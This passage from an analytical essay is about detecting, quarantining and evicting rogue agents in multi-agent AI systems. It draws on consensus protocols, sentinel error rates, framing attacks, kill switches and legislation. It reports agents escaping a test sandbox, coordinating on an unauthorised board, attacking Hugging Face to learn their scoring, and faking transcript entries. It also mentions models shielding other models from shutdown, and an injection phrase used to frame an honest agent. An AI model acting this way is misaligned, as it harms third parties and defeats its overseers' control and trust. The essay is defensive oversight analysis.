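Suppose that validators with 40 of every 100 units of deposit disappear. The remaining 60 units fall short of the required two thirds. Ignoring any losses by the validators still present, their 60 units become two thirds of the total once the absent 40 have shrunk to 30, leaving 90 in all. By the formula, this takes about 3,100 epochs, or 14 days. Eviction would have to remove 10 of the original 100 units to achieve the same result, which would take about two months with 36 million ETH on deposit and the present exit limit.

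The leak therefore sanctions absent validators by reducing their voting power, which works faster than evicting them and lets them remain members. If they come back, they can vote with what remains of their deposits. The protocol ejects a validator only when its deposit has fallen to 16 ETH, which takes about three weeks for one that started with 32 ETH.

The protocol suspends voting rewards during a leak, so even validators that are present lose income. eth2book explains that this raises the cost for an attacker who might otherwise profit from causing a leak.

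### Two halves that drain each other

The leak treats silent validators as absent, but in a network split they may be working normally on the other side. Suppose a broken connection splits the validators into two groups with equal deposits. Each group's copy of the ledger records the other group as absent and drains its deposits, but only in that copy. After about three weeks, each group holds two thirds of the deposits in its own copy and starts to finalise blocks. When the connection returns, there are two final ledgers that may contradict each other. For example, a customer could have spent the same money in both.

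Slashing offers no protection here because every validator voted on only one side. None has contradicted itself, so there is no evidence against any of them. The rule that restores liveness has therefore broken safety, even though no validator committed a violation.

Attackers can shorten the wait by voting on both sides of a split. If they hold 20 units in 100 and the honest 80 split evenly, each side counts 60 units as present and 40 as absent, as in the earlier example, and finalises its own ledger after two weeks instead of three. The attackers have contradicted themselves, but nobody can prove it without votes from both sides. Pavloff, Amoussou-Guenou and Tucci-Piergiovanni (2024) analyse this kind of attack in *Byzantine Attacks Exploiting Penalties in Ethereum PoS*. They also find cases in which malicious validators start with less than a third of the voting power and end up with more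 than a third, because the leak shrinks the honest validators' deposits.

These results are theoretical. Ethereum had its first inactivity leak in May 2023, but the danger arises only if the network stays split for weeks, which gives operators time to notice and try to reconnect the two sides. Ethereum's designers set a time limit on waiting, and anyone who accepts a payment during a long split bears the risk. Mazières defended the opposite choice for Stellar, where a group without a quorum waits as long as necessary.

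## What happens when the sentinel is wrong or corrupt?

A sentinel that judges the meaning of messages does not have signed proof of guilt, as Ethereum does. It will sometimes accuse honest agents by mistake, and rogue agents can trick it into making false accusations. The sentinel may also be corrupt.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 per cent of a society's messages are attacks, and its sentinel performs as Gemma 4 did when Gosmar and Dahl tested it, with a recall of 0.838 and a false-positive rate of 0.114. Out of 10,000 messages, 100 are attacks, and the sentinel flags about 84 of them. It also flags about 1,129 of the 9,900 harmless messages, so only about 7 per cent of its flags are correct. In the test, where half of the messages were attacks, 88 per cent of its flags were correct.

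False alarms also build up against individual agents. If errors are independent, the chance that an honest agent sends 20 messages without a flag is 0.886²⁰, or about 9 per cent. A "three strikes" rule would evict 40 per cent of honest agents within 20 messages.

The coordinator could wait for more flags, but then it would miss more rogues. The table shows the trade-off in a society of 100 agents that send 20 messages each. One agent is a rogue, and five of its messages are attacks.

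| Flags needed for an accusation | Honest agents accused, on average | Chance of accusing the rogue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | Almost 100% |
| 3 | 40 | 99% |
| 6 | 2 | 59% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 14% |

No row describes a sentinel that could safely evict agents by itself. Some agents may also fare worse than the rows show, because errors are unlikely to be independent. An agent whose job is to report security flaws may trigger the sentinel every day, while most other agents never do. Requiring more flags would protect the others but not that agent.

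These figures probably overstate the problem in ordinary traffic, because Gosmar and Dahl deliberately made the harmless test messages hard to classify. If the false-positive rate were 1 per cent, the sentinel would flag only 18 per cent of honest agents at least once in 20 messages, and about one in a thousand would be flagged three times. Even then, more than half of all flags would be wrong. For nine in ten flags to be correct, the rate would have to fall below about 0.1 per cent.

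### Would several sentinels do better?

An obvious remedy is to have three sentinels judge each message and to flag it only if at least two agree. If p is the chance that one sentinel flags a message, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two of them do is

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

A majority vote among three sentinels lowers the false-positive rate from 11.4 to 3.6 per cent and raises recall from 84 to 93 per cent. Even so, if attacks make up 1 per cent of messages, only about 21 per cent of the flags would be correct. Requiring all three sentinels to agree would raise that share to 80 per cent, but they would catch only 59 per cent of attacks.

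Copies of one model don't give independent judgements. Gosmar and Dahl ran Gemma 4 twice on all 1,000 messages, with settings that minimise randomness, and got the same verdicts both times. Three such copies would use three times as much computation as one and make the same mistakes. Johnson makes the same objection to votes among agents that share a language model, since the mathematical case for trusting a majority depends on the judges being independent. More random settings would make the copies disagree occasionally, but they would all still miss whatever the model fails to recognise.

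Using different kinds of detector doesn't guarantee independent errors either. In Gosmar and Dahl's test, the fixed rules wrongly flagged 50 of the 500 harmless messages and Gemma 4 wrongly flagged 57. If their errors had been independent, both would have wrongly flagged about six of the same messages. They overlapped on 23, probably because the same deliberately misleading messages fooled both.

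Gosmar and Dahl also calculated how a majority vote among the rules, the behavioural check and Gemma 4 would perform. The false-positive rate fell to 4.6 per cent, but recall fell to 31.6 per cent, because the two simpler detectors missed most attacks and could outvote the model. If 1 per cent of messages were attacks, between 6 and 7 per cent of the panel's flags would be correct, a slightly smaller share than with Gemma 4 alone. A useful panel needs detectors that are individually good and fail on different messages, and its designers have to measure both.

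Judges can also lose their independence by copying one another. To prevent this, Johnson's protocol hides every vote until voting closes. In the simulation, this raised precision by 8.2 to 8.6 percentage points, more than any other single component. Hiding votes doesn't help if the judges are all prone to the same errors.

### When an agent is only slow

Sentinels also misjudge why an agent has gone silent. In an asynchronous network, a message or a step of computation can take any length of time. Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), trace several famous impossibility results to the fact that nobody in such a network can tell whether a process has crashed or is only "very slow".

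Suppose a sentinel has waited 30 seconds for the payer's reply. The payer may have crashed, or its reply may arrive one second later. The sentinel has received the same messages in both cases, so any rule it follows must give the same answer. A longer deadline doesn't solve the problem, because the reply could take longer still.

Chandra and Toueg let the detector make mistakes and design the rest of the system to tolerate them. Each process keeps its own list of suspects, based on regular signals from the others. If a signal is late, the process adds the sender to its list. If the signal arrives later, the process removes the sender and allows it more time in future. For example, if an agent's signals are never more than 35 seconds apart and the deadline starts at 10 seconds and grows by 10 after each mistake, the detector can wrongly suspect that agent at most three times.

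The detector has to meet only two conditions. Every crashed process must eventually be suspected for good by at least one working process, and at least one working process must eventually be free of suspicion by the other working processes. Chandra and Toueg prove that this is enough for the members to reach agreement if a majority of them keep working, even if the detector never stops making mistakes about the others. If the detector fails to meet the conditions, their algorithm may lose liveness, meaning that it never reaches a decision, but it keeps safety, meaning that it never produces contradictory decisions.

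Chandra and Toueg contrast this with Isis, a toolkit for building distributed systems that removed any process it suspected and forced it to crash. Other programs therefore never saw a false suspicion, because every suspected process had in fact crashed. But each time a deadline expired too early, the system lost a working process, and losing too many could shut it down. Isis therefore needed cautious deadlines, which at the time were longer than 10 seconds. Chandra and Toueg could set theirs closer to the average delay, because a mistake only slowed things down.

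Their proofs cover only processes that crash. A rogue agent could cheat by replying late on purpose to get longer deadlines, so a society with rogues should limit how long a deadline can become.

Language-model agents need a further check, because one may keep sending regular signals after its work has stopped. The draft Agent Status Protocol by Gosmar and colleagues lets an agent report a counter that rises with each completed step. If the counter stops for longer than a limit set by the agent, the server marks the agent as stalled, unless the agent is waiting for a person's approval or for another agent. Each agent sets its own limit because some tasks, such as generating an image, can take much longer than writing text.

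### How to frame an honest agent

A rogue agent can exploit the sentinel's errors to harm other agents. The simplest method is to send a message in another agent's name. In Gosmar and Dahl's prototype, each message names its sender in an ordinary text field, and the published code for the entry point passes on whatever it receives. The coordinator's policy is to quarantine any sender involved in a severe alert, such as one triggered by more than eight messages in ten seconds. Anyone able to post could therefore get the planner agent quarantined by forging nine messages in its name within ten seconds, or a single message that says "ignore previous instructions".

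The prototype is a demonstration, and a deployed system should check who sent each message. Gosmar and colleagues require this for status reports, and the server rejects any report where the agent's name doesn't match the credential. Without such a check, the coordinator can't rely on the sentinel to identify an impostor. Gemma 4 often mislabelled impersonation as prompt injection, and a coordinator that trusted that label would punish the agent whose name the impostor had used.

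Authentication doesn't prevent every kind of framing. A rogue can send the victim a document containing an attack and ask for a summary. If the victim quotes the attack, the sentinel may flag the victim, whose signature on the message is genuine. A rogue can also flood the victim with requests until its replies are late, then report it as dead. Several rogues can file matching complaints against the victim.

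Gosmar and colleagues limit the effect of false complaints by treating other agents' reports as observations. If the courier reports that the payer keeps timing out, the server shows this next to the payer's own report instead of replacing it. Only a sentinel, a coordinator or an operator with the right credential can restrict another agent. This stops ordinary members from framing one another directly, but makes a sentinel's credential more valuable to steal.

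A rogue agent can benefit more from the eviction of an innocent agent than from hiding its own offence, because the eviction removes an honest vote and may leave the society without enough honest votes to protect its decisions.

### What wrongful punishment does to a group

Experiments with people show how false accusations can affect a group. Ambrus and Greiner (2012), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, studied groups of three players over 50 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and either kept them or put them all into a common project, which paid 10 tokens to each member. In half of the treatments, the public record had a 10 per cent chance of showing a contribution as "no contribution", but it never showed a contribution when a player had kept the tokens.

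In some treatments, players could pay to punish each other. Each token they spent took 3 points from the target under regular punishment and 6 under strong punishment. The table gives the averages per round for the 339 students in the 2011 working version by Ambrus and Greiner.

| Records | Measure | No punishment | Regular | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Contribution | 5.59 | 12.40 | 17.61 |
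| Accurate | Net earnings | 22.80 | 23.66 | 25.45 |
| Sometimes wrong | Contribution | 4.04 | 9.60 | 16.04 |
| Sometimes wrong | Net earnings | 22.02 | 19.10 | 23.48 |

With accurate records, punishment raised contributions, and strong punishment also raised earnings significantly. When records were sometimes wrong, regular punishment still raised contributions, but players earned less than if nobody had been able to punish. They spent more than twice as many tokens on punishment as players with accurate records. Punished contributors were less likely to contribute in the next round.

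The fall in earnings from 22.02 to 19.10 is less certain than it looks in the table, because it is statistically significant in Ambrus and Greiner's regression but not in a simpler test that compares group averages (p = 0.319). When records were unreliable, strong punishment did better than regular punishment and left earnings about the same as with no punishment.

This result doesn't show that a society with an unreliable sentinel should choose the harshest sanction, because the punished players lost points but stayed in the group and could contribute again in the next round. An evicted agent can't. Software also may not react as the students did. An agent without memory can't become discouraged, but its operator can withdraw it from a society that keeps punishing it when it has done nothing wrong.

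It also matters who decides on punishment. *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2019) reports a later experiment in which groups that voted on punishment cooperated more and earned more, whether or not they could observe contributions accurately. The paper attributes this mainly to less punishment of people who had contributed. A vote can thus restrain malicious accusers, although it can't correct a false record that every voter believes.

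### Quarantine, evidence and appeal

A coordinator doesn't need to be as sure of guilt to quarantine an agent as it does to evict one. Suppose that removing a guilty agent prevents harm H, that removing an innocent one costs C, and that the chance of guilt is p. Removal is worthwhile on average if pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which means that

p > C / (C + H).

If H is 10 and quarantining an innocent agent for an hour does 0.5 units of harm, quarantine is justified once the chance of guilt exceeds about 5 per cent. If evicting an innocent agent does 90 units of harm, the coordinator should be at least 90 per cent sure of guilt before evicting one. A single flag that is right 7 per cent of the time would justify quarantine but not eviction.

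Quarantine does little harm only if somebody reviews it quickly. If 100 agents each send 20 messages a day and 1 per cent of the messages are attacks, Gemma 4 would raise about 240 flags a day. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take a person 20 hours. The coordinator can reduce the load by holding the suspicious message first and quarantining the agent only if other evidence supports the flag. It can also restrict just the agent's riskier powers, such as making payments, and let the rest of its work continue.

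The more severe the sanction, the stronger the evidence should be. If 1 per cent of messages are attacks, four independent sentinels like Gemma 4 would have to agree before the coordinator could be 90 per cent sure that a message was an attack. Since real sentinels aren't independent, the coordinator should look for other kinds of evidence, such as a record of the tools the agent used or its answer to a direct question. Evidence that anybody can check, like Ethereum's signed contradictions, is even better. Before evicting an agent, the coordinator should also confirm that the agent sent the message and wasn't quoting somebody else.

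An appeal gives the accused agent or its operator a chance to have a sentinel's mistake corrected. It needs its own channel, because a quarantine can silence the agent. In Gosmar and Dahl's prototype, for instance, the coordinator's relay drops every message from a quarantined sender. The agent's access should stay restricted during the appeal, or a rogue could appeal just to gain time.

Johnson's protocol has a procedure for disputed knowledge base entries that could also handle disputed sanctions. A panel with none of the original reviewers hears the case, and more members must take part than in the first review. Each agent can file only a limited number of disputes in a given period, and it gains reputation if its challenge succeeds and loses some if it fails. In urgent cases, such as leaked personal data, a reviewer can hide the entry immediately, and a full review follows. An agent is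 penalized more for an unfounded urgent report than for an ordinary failed challenge. Johnson's simulation did not test the limits on disputes.

Penalties for unfounded reports discourage agents from framing others, but they would be a poor way to discipline sentinels. When attacks are 1 per cent of messages, about 13 of every 14 flags from an honest sentinel like Gemma 4 are wrong. If every wrong flag brought a penalty, the sentinel would do best to flag nothing. It would be better to have sentinels state how confident they are and to penalise those whose stated confidence proves badly wrong over many cases.

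Chandra and Toueg have a formal version of reinstatement, called "repentance". If a process learns that its suspicion was mistaken, for instance because the suspect answers a question, it must eventually remove the suspect from its list. Reinstating an agent in a society of agents takes more than updating a list. The agent needs new credentials, and other members have to correct what they recorded about it. If a standby has taken over its role, the agent should return as the new standby, so that two agents don't hold the same authority. The coordinator should also save an agent's memory before terminating it, because otherwise there may be nothing to reinstate.

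Reputation needs an explicit correction too. In Johnson's formula, one sanction can lower an established agent's reputation from 0.99 to 0.98, and the agent would then need 99 more good outcomes to recover. Lifting a wrongful sanction should therefore include deleting it from the agent's record.

### Who watches the sentinels?

All these safeguards depend on agents that could break the rules themselves. A sentinel may ignore a friend's offences or invent offences by a rival. If it is a language model, an attacker can put instructions to it in the messages it inspects. In reported experiments, language models have also acted to protect other models from shutdown, so a sentinel built on such a model may not be neutral.

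Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum (2007) analysed the general problem in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* ("where there is law, there is punishment"). A rule that agents can break needs further rules requiring someone to check for violations and react to them. But the enforcers can break those rules too, so they need enforcers of their own, and so on. The chain can end in regimentation, which means that the system makes the next violation impossible.

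In Yan, Nardin and colleagues' programming language, the program itself orders the removal of an agent that fails to apply a fine. Nobody has to watch the program if it works as written and no agent can change it. Mutual monitoring also avoids an endless chain of monitors, because the members check one another, but Alechina and colleagues' scheme still relies on a payment system that every member must follow.

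Regimentation makes a rule impossible to break, which can end the chain of sentinels watching sentinels, but only for things the society controls, such as credentials and message channels. Software can block anyone from revoking a credential without two signatures, but it can't ensure that the signers judged the evidence correctly. People also have to write and maintain the software, so the final responsibility lies with them.

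A society can limit the power of any one enforcer by separating the detection of violations from deciding on sanctions and carrying them out, and by separating those two tasks from each other. Gosmar and Dahl separate only detection. Their coordinator decides on sanctions, imposes them, writes the detection rules and sets the thresholds. Johnson separates decision from execution by having reviewers vote and a separate program carry out the result. That program can't vote or submit content.

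*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) goes further and applies the separation of powers to everything agents do. One branch sets the rules for a task, another performs it, and a third verifies the result before anyone releases it. Ruan worries that an agent that plans, performs and evaluates its own work has nobody to check it. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and Ruan belongs to the foundation whose blockchain platform it promotes. Its main example, a cross-border financial settlement, is a design that has not been deployed.

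Splitting the power to evict between two agents makes wrongful evictions rarer but justified ones harder. Suppose that a sentinel and a coordinator must both agree to an eviction, and that each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being corrupt. There is a 0.25 per cent chance that both are corrupt and can evict an innocent agent, but an almost 10 per cent chance that at least one is corrupt and can block the eviction of a guilty agent. A reasonable compromise is to let either of them order a short quarantine alone but require both for an eviction. The calculation doesn't hold if they run on the same model, because their failures are then not independent, which is also why a vote among copies is unreliable.

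In March 2026, IT Brew reported that Gartner wants companies to control their guardian agents with "robust metagovernance controls", including real-time monitoring and timestamped logs that nobody can alter. Such logs help investigators reconstruct a wrongful eviction, but they don't prevent it. The logs also need to be outside the sentinel's control. In Gosmar and Dahl's design, the sentinel records its own actions, so a corrupt one could leave some out.

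An operator can test a sentinel more directly by planting known attacks and known harmless messages in its traffic. A sentinel with a recall of 0.838 should catch about 84 of 100 planted attacks that resemble the original test. If it catches only 60, that is very unlikely to be bad luck, and the operator should look for a fault, a changed model or corruption. Planting harmless messages from different agents can show whether the sentinel singles out one agent. The planted messages have to look like ordinary traffic, because a corrupt sentinel that recognises a test could behave well only while it is being tested.

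### Losing the sentinel

A society that depends on one sentinel gives attackers an obvious first target. They may be able to overload it with harmless messages instead of breaking into it. On a laptop, Gemma 4 could read only about six messages a minute, while a single sender could post 48 a minute without triggering the prototype's check for bursts. After ten minutes at that rate, a new attack would wait more than an hour for inspection.

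Designers must decide what happens while the sentinel is overloaded or down. If messages continue to flow, they go unchecked. If the society stops or restricts the agents that have lost their monitor, as Gosmar and colleagues suggest, an attacker can disable many honest agents by disabling one sentinel. A second sentinel reduces this risk. If each sentinel is down 1 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, both are down for about four minutes in a 30-day month, compared with seven hours for a single sentinel. But two sentinels running the same software on the same host would often fail together.

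Losing a sentinel can do more damage than the number of missed violations suggests, as *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates* (Flack, Girvan and colleagues, 2006) illustrates with pigtailed macaques. In a large captive group, a few individuals policed the others by occasionally intervening in fights. When the researchers temporarily removed these individuals, the remaining macaques formed smaller, less diverse and less integrated networks for grooming, playing and sitting together. Policing had apparently made it safer to interact with a wide range of partners.

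One group of macaques can't show how software agents would behave. But in the Brown University experiment, players' contributions also collapsed in the last round, after which nobody could expel them. A sentinel that rarely intervenes may therefore still be useful, and a nearly empty log isn't a good enough reason for its operator to switch it off.

The eviction constraint applies to a corrupt sentinel as it does to any other agent. Before removing the sentinel, the coordinator should have a replacement reading the same messages. It should then reopen the cases of agents sanctioned based on the old sentinel's reports, and check the agents the old sentinel had cleared.

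## Can an eviction be made to hold on the open internet?

The purchasing society's coordinator can evict the buyer because it can identify the buyer, controls the supplier account, has authority to cut the buyer off, and can refuse to readmit it. On the open internet, at least one of these conditions is usually missing. An agent may have no fixed identity, and the services it uses may belong to dozens of companies. The people with authority to stop it may not know it is misbehaving. After an eviction, the agent's owner can often restart the same program under another name.

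Ethereum isn't designed to prevent such returns. The protocol doesn't record who owns a validator, so the owner of a slashed one can lock up another 32 ETH and start again with a new key. This is expensive because the owner must find a second deposit while the first is still locked, but most online services don't require a deposit.

### The price of a free name

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied what happens to cooperation when people can freely take new names. In their model, many players meet repeatedly at random. The players have finite lives, occasionally make mistakes, and can change their identities whenever they like. A player with a bad record can therefore escape it by taking a new name.

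Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from players with established reputations. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation. The society has to distrust all newcomers because it can't tell the honest ones from returning cheats.

Suppose an agent earns 2 for obeying and 10 for cheating an obedient partner, as in Brafman and Tennenholtz's payoffs. If the society evicts every cheat at once but lets it return under a new name, the cheat can earn 10 in every meeting. If newcomers earn nothing in their first four meetings, a cheat that keeps returning earns 10 every five meetings, or 2 per meeting, the same as for obeying. Adding a fifth meeting without earnings makes cheating worse than obeying, but every honest newcomer then gives up 10 before the society treats it as a member.

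The same problem limits reputation scores. In Johnson's formula, a newcomer starts at 0.50, and an agent with three good outcomes and ten bad ones has about 0.27. If that agent can register again, its score returns to 0.50. A score below the newcomer's does not deter an agent that can re-register for free, so the designer has to start newcomers at the lowest score.

Ford and Strauss, at MIT, argue that disposable identities cause the trouble, not anonymity itself. They propose "pseudonym parties", in-person gatherings where each attendee receives one online persona. A ban would then hold even if nobody knew the person's real name.

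A ban works less well for software agents, because one person can run a thousand of them. It would have to cover the operator, who may be a company that runs agents for thousands of customers. Banning that company would evict all of its customers' agents because one agent went rogue.

### What an agent identifier identifies

A software agent consists of a model, instructions, stored memory and credentials, and its owner can copy all of them. Banning one credential doesn't stop the program from using another, and a ban on one exact version of the program fails as soon as somebody changes a line of it. An identifier is therefore most useful if it leads to a person or company that has to answer for the agent, whatever program it is running.

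Security specialists interviewed for IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* recommend that companies list all their agents and give each one its own identity, separate from that of the employee who launched it. An administrator can then revoke the agent's access without locking out the employee. They also recommend permissions limited to one task and credentials that expire. Expiry ends an agent's access even if nobody notices a violation.

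All this works where one organisation issues the credentials and controls the resources. But an unrelated website has no reason to recognise another company's identifiers, and if it refuses agents without an identifier it trusts, it again penalises newcomers. Identifiers also fail when an agent uses somebody else's credentials, as agents did in the most serious incident so far.

### The Hugging Face incident

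In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit security flaws. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated what happened. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and according to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would be scored.

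The table follows the technical report by OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and finds unauthorised internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders trace it to a test, but on-call staff advise that they need not stop the run |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of a shared internal service; they take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
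| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion, informs Hugging Face and begins containment |
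| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work involving the main model's family |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version from that family, which it had missed |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its monitoring system uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a correlation between several alerts exposed the intrusion, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The agents last acted there on 13 July, about four and a half days after their first action, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). By then the security team had cut the agents' network access. It also replaced the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines.

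Hugging Face could therefore evict the agents from its own systems, but it couldn't stop them, and three days later it still didn't know which model they ran on. OpenAI could have stopped them at any time but didn't know they were attacking another company. OpenAI took its first containment measures seven days after the attack ended and shut down the last version of the model nine days after that.

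Hugging Face also had trouble using AI to analyse the attack. The safety filters on leading commercial models blocked the material because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face used an openly available model on its own computers instead. A sentinel that depends on an outside provider's model could fail in the same way during an attack.

OpenAI's first attempt at removal, on 5 July, held for only three days. The agents that built the next message board belonged to new test runs, but OpenAI had trained their model during the weeks when agents were using an earlier board. Revoking the old agents' credentials did not remove what the model had learned. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access. To prevent a return, an eviction has to cover the model and any material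 left behind, as well as the agent's name.

### Watching agents one at a time

A sentinel that monitored each agent separately would have missed much of what made the group effective. METR concluded that the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which makes little sense to an observer who sees only one agent's task and score. Some also arranged for information to reach the board after their own runs had ended.

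Removing the apparent leader would probably not have stopped the group either. On 9 July, one agent sent nearly 20 per cent of all work assignments on the board. By 11 July its share had fallen to about 5 per cent, as other coordinators became more active. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same time, for reasons METR doesn't know. These included the runs of all the central coordinators of the attack that METR had identified. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, which may be evidence that stopping a whole group at once works. It is unclear how much of the fall came from the runs ending, because the attack had also stopped producing information the agents could use.

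Monitoring individual agents could still have revealed the violation, because agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor such reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight, and METR's investigation did not cover the company's safeguards or response.

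OpenAI's staff also had warnings they didn't act on, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises. According to OpenAI, in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board or understand what communication between the agents meant. Better detection would not have helped much if the on-call staff had again decided to let the run continue.

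OpenAI has since changed that default. The company now expects the responsible teams to pause the activity if they receive a severe alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. It is also working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody responds. This is sensible for a test, because pausing one does little harm. A society that performs a service for others would need a backup to keep the service running before it could adopt the same rule.

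The evidence has limits. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, within a scope agreed with the company, and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had faked, although METR found only small-scale cases. The account of when OpenAI noticed the problem and how it responded comes mostly from OpenAI.

### Off switches for sale

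By the autumn of 2026, several companies were selling ways to stop rogue agents. CrowdStrike, a security company that had advised OpenAI on its investigation, announced its AI Kill Switch in November. According to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*, an authorised administrator triggers the software, which stops the agent, keeps it from restarting on a chosen machine or group of machines, bars it from the company's network and records each action.

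The switch is part of Falcon Guardian, which lists the agents running on a company's Windows and macOS devices, as SC Media's *CrowdStrike unveils Falcon Guardian to secure AI agents* (2026) reports. Inside one company, the product could meet all four conditions for an eviction. It identifies the agent, can cut its access and blocks a relaunch, and the company has the authority to use it. It cannot stop a copy running on a machine outside the company.

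CrowdStrike (2026) claims that the switch terminates rogue agents "at the root", but according to TechRadar it stops them at a gateway first, with support on the device where the agent runs to follow "soon". Until then, the switch may be closer to a quarantine than a termination. Neither TechRadar nor Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* reports an independent test.

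Rival products offer more selective or faster ways to stop agents. JetStream Security says that its software can isolate and restart one agent while the rest keep working. In IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, its co-founder, Jared Phipps, says that most rogue agents are stuck in a loop that wastes money, not planning an attack. A restart is a reasonable remedy for such loops. Trust3 AI's switch can stop an agent without waiting for a person when the agent's security score falls below a threshold, but it will also stop an honest agent if its score is wrongly low.

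Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, objected in Cybernews that stopping an agent is easier than knowing which one to stop, acting in time and proving afterwards what the agent did. Parnes has a commercial interest in detection, but the July incident supports his point. OpenAI could have ended its own tests at any time but did not know that it should. In a survey by WanAware, which sells monitoring software, nine in ten IT leaders said they could find rogue agents, but only 26 per cent thought they could measure the agents' impact within minutes.

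### Practising the stop

A company can test whether its shutdown switch works before it needs it. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that it has stopped acting and can no longer reach any system. An agent's agreement to stop is not enough if its software still lets it use its tools. The article recommends running the drill before giving agents access to real systems, and on whole teams of agents, because tests of single agents can miss what they do together.

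In the purchasing society, testers could tell the buyer to stand down partway through a purchase and watch whether the planner or the courier completes it. They could then stop all five agents at once and measure how long it takes until every process, scheduled task and copy is gone. OpenAI's first containment measures came on 20 July, so its time for the main model's family would have been nine days.

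A drill should also test whether the remaining agents can still do their work, which is the other half of the eviction constraint. A team that stops perfectly but leaves the supplier account locked has failed. Even a successful drill is limited evidence, because an agent that recognises a test may behave differently in a real emergency, and the result may not hold once the model changes.

### Switching off a whole model

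Some legislators want the government to be able to order a much broader stop. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would cover companies that offer others an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and earn at least $500 million a year from that system.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require those companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, end or suspend users' access, and shut the system down. If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, the Secretary could order the company to take proportionate action. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force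 meanwhile.

Covered incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage. They also include any "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines so broadly that a model pursuing an unintended goal could qualify without harming anyone. The bill would then rely on its requirement of proportionate action to prevent an excessive response.

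Supporters of the bill argue that no law currently requires developers to be able to intervene. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, says that the Department of Commerce had to make awkward use of an export law to shut down two of Anthropic's models. A dedicated law would give the government a clear procedure and the company a right of appeal. Supporters also argue that customers will trust AI with more important work if somebody can reliably stop it.

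Lieu's office also cites the Hugging Face incident, but the bill might not have covered it. The bill's definition of an incident excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a structured test when they attacked. Lawyers could argue that the exclusion ends where the agents leave the test. Its definition of a covered company also refers to technology that the company offers to others, but an internal prototype did most of the damage. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol, which Lieu's office blames, played a smaller part.

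The main objection to shutting down a model is that services depend on it. A shutdown stops every agent that runs on the model, including the honest ones and any standby. If a society has ten members and a quorum of seven, and four members run on the same model, a shutdown leaves six, which is too few to decide anything. Designers should therefore plan for the possibility that all the agents on one model could be lost at once.

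The bill partly accounts for this problem. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, as well as milder measures such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability, or moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. But considering a backup doesn't guarantee that one exists, and a model's developer may not know which hospital or power company relies on it through somebody else's software. IT Brew adds that when a model is built into business software, it is unclear whether the vendor or the customer should shut it down.

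On 6 August, Rep. Ted Lieu said Congress needed to pass the bill before the end of the year (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). IT Brew still described it as a proposal in the autumn, and reported that a Senate bill announced in September also called for an "emergency button".

### When nobody controls the machines

A shutdown order works only if a company still controls the computers running the model. It doesn't affect copies elsewhere, such as copies of a model that its developer has published for anyone to download. Vox describes a more extreme possibility, in which a rogue AI copies itself across so many servers that stopping it might require shutting down large parts of the internet.

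Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three last resorts for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The first is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, produced by a nuclear explosion far above the ground, which can damage electronics over a wide area. The second is shutting down the global internet. The third is releasing a specialised AI to fight the rogue one. Vermeer considered these options because a government could in principle carry them out alone and quickly.

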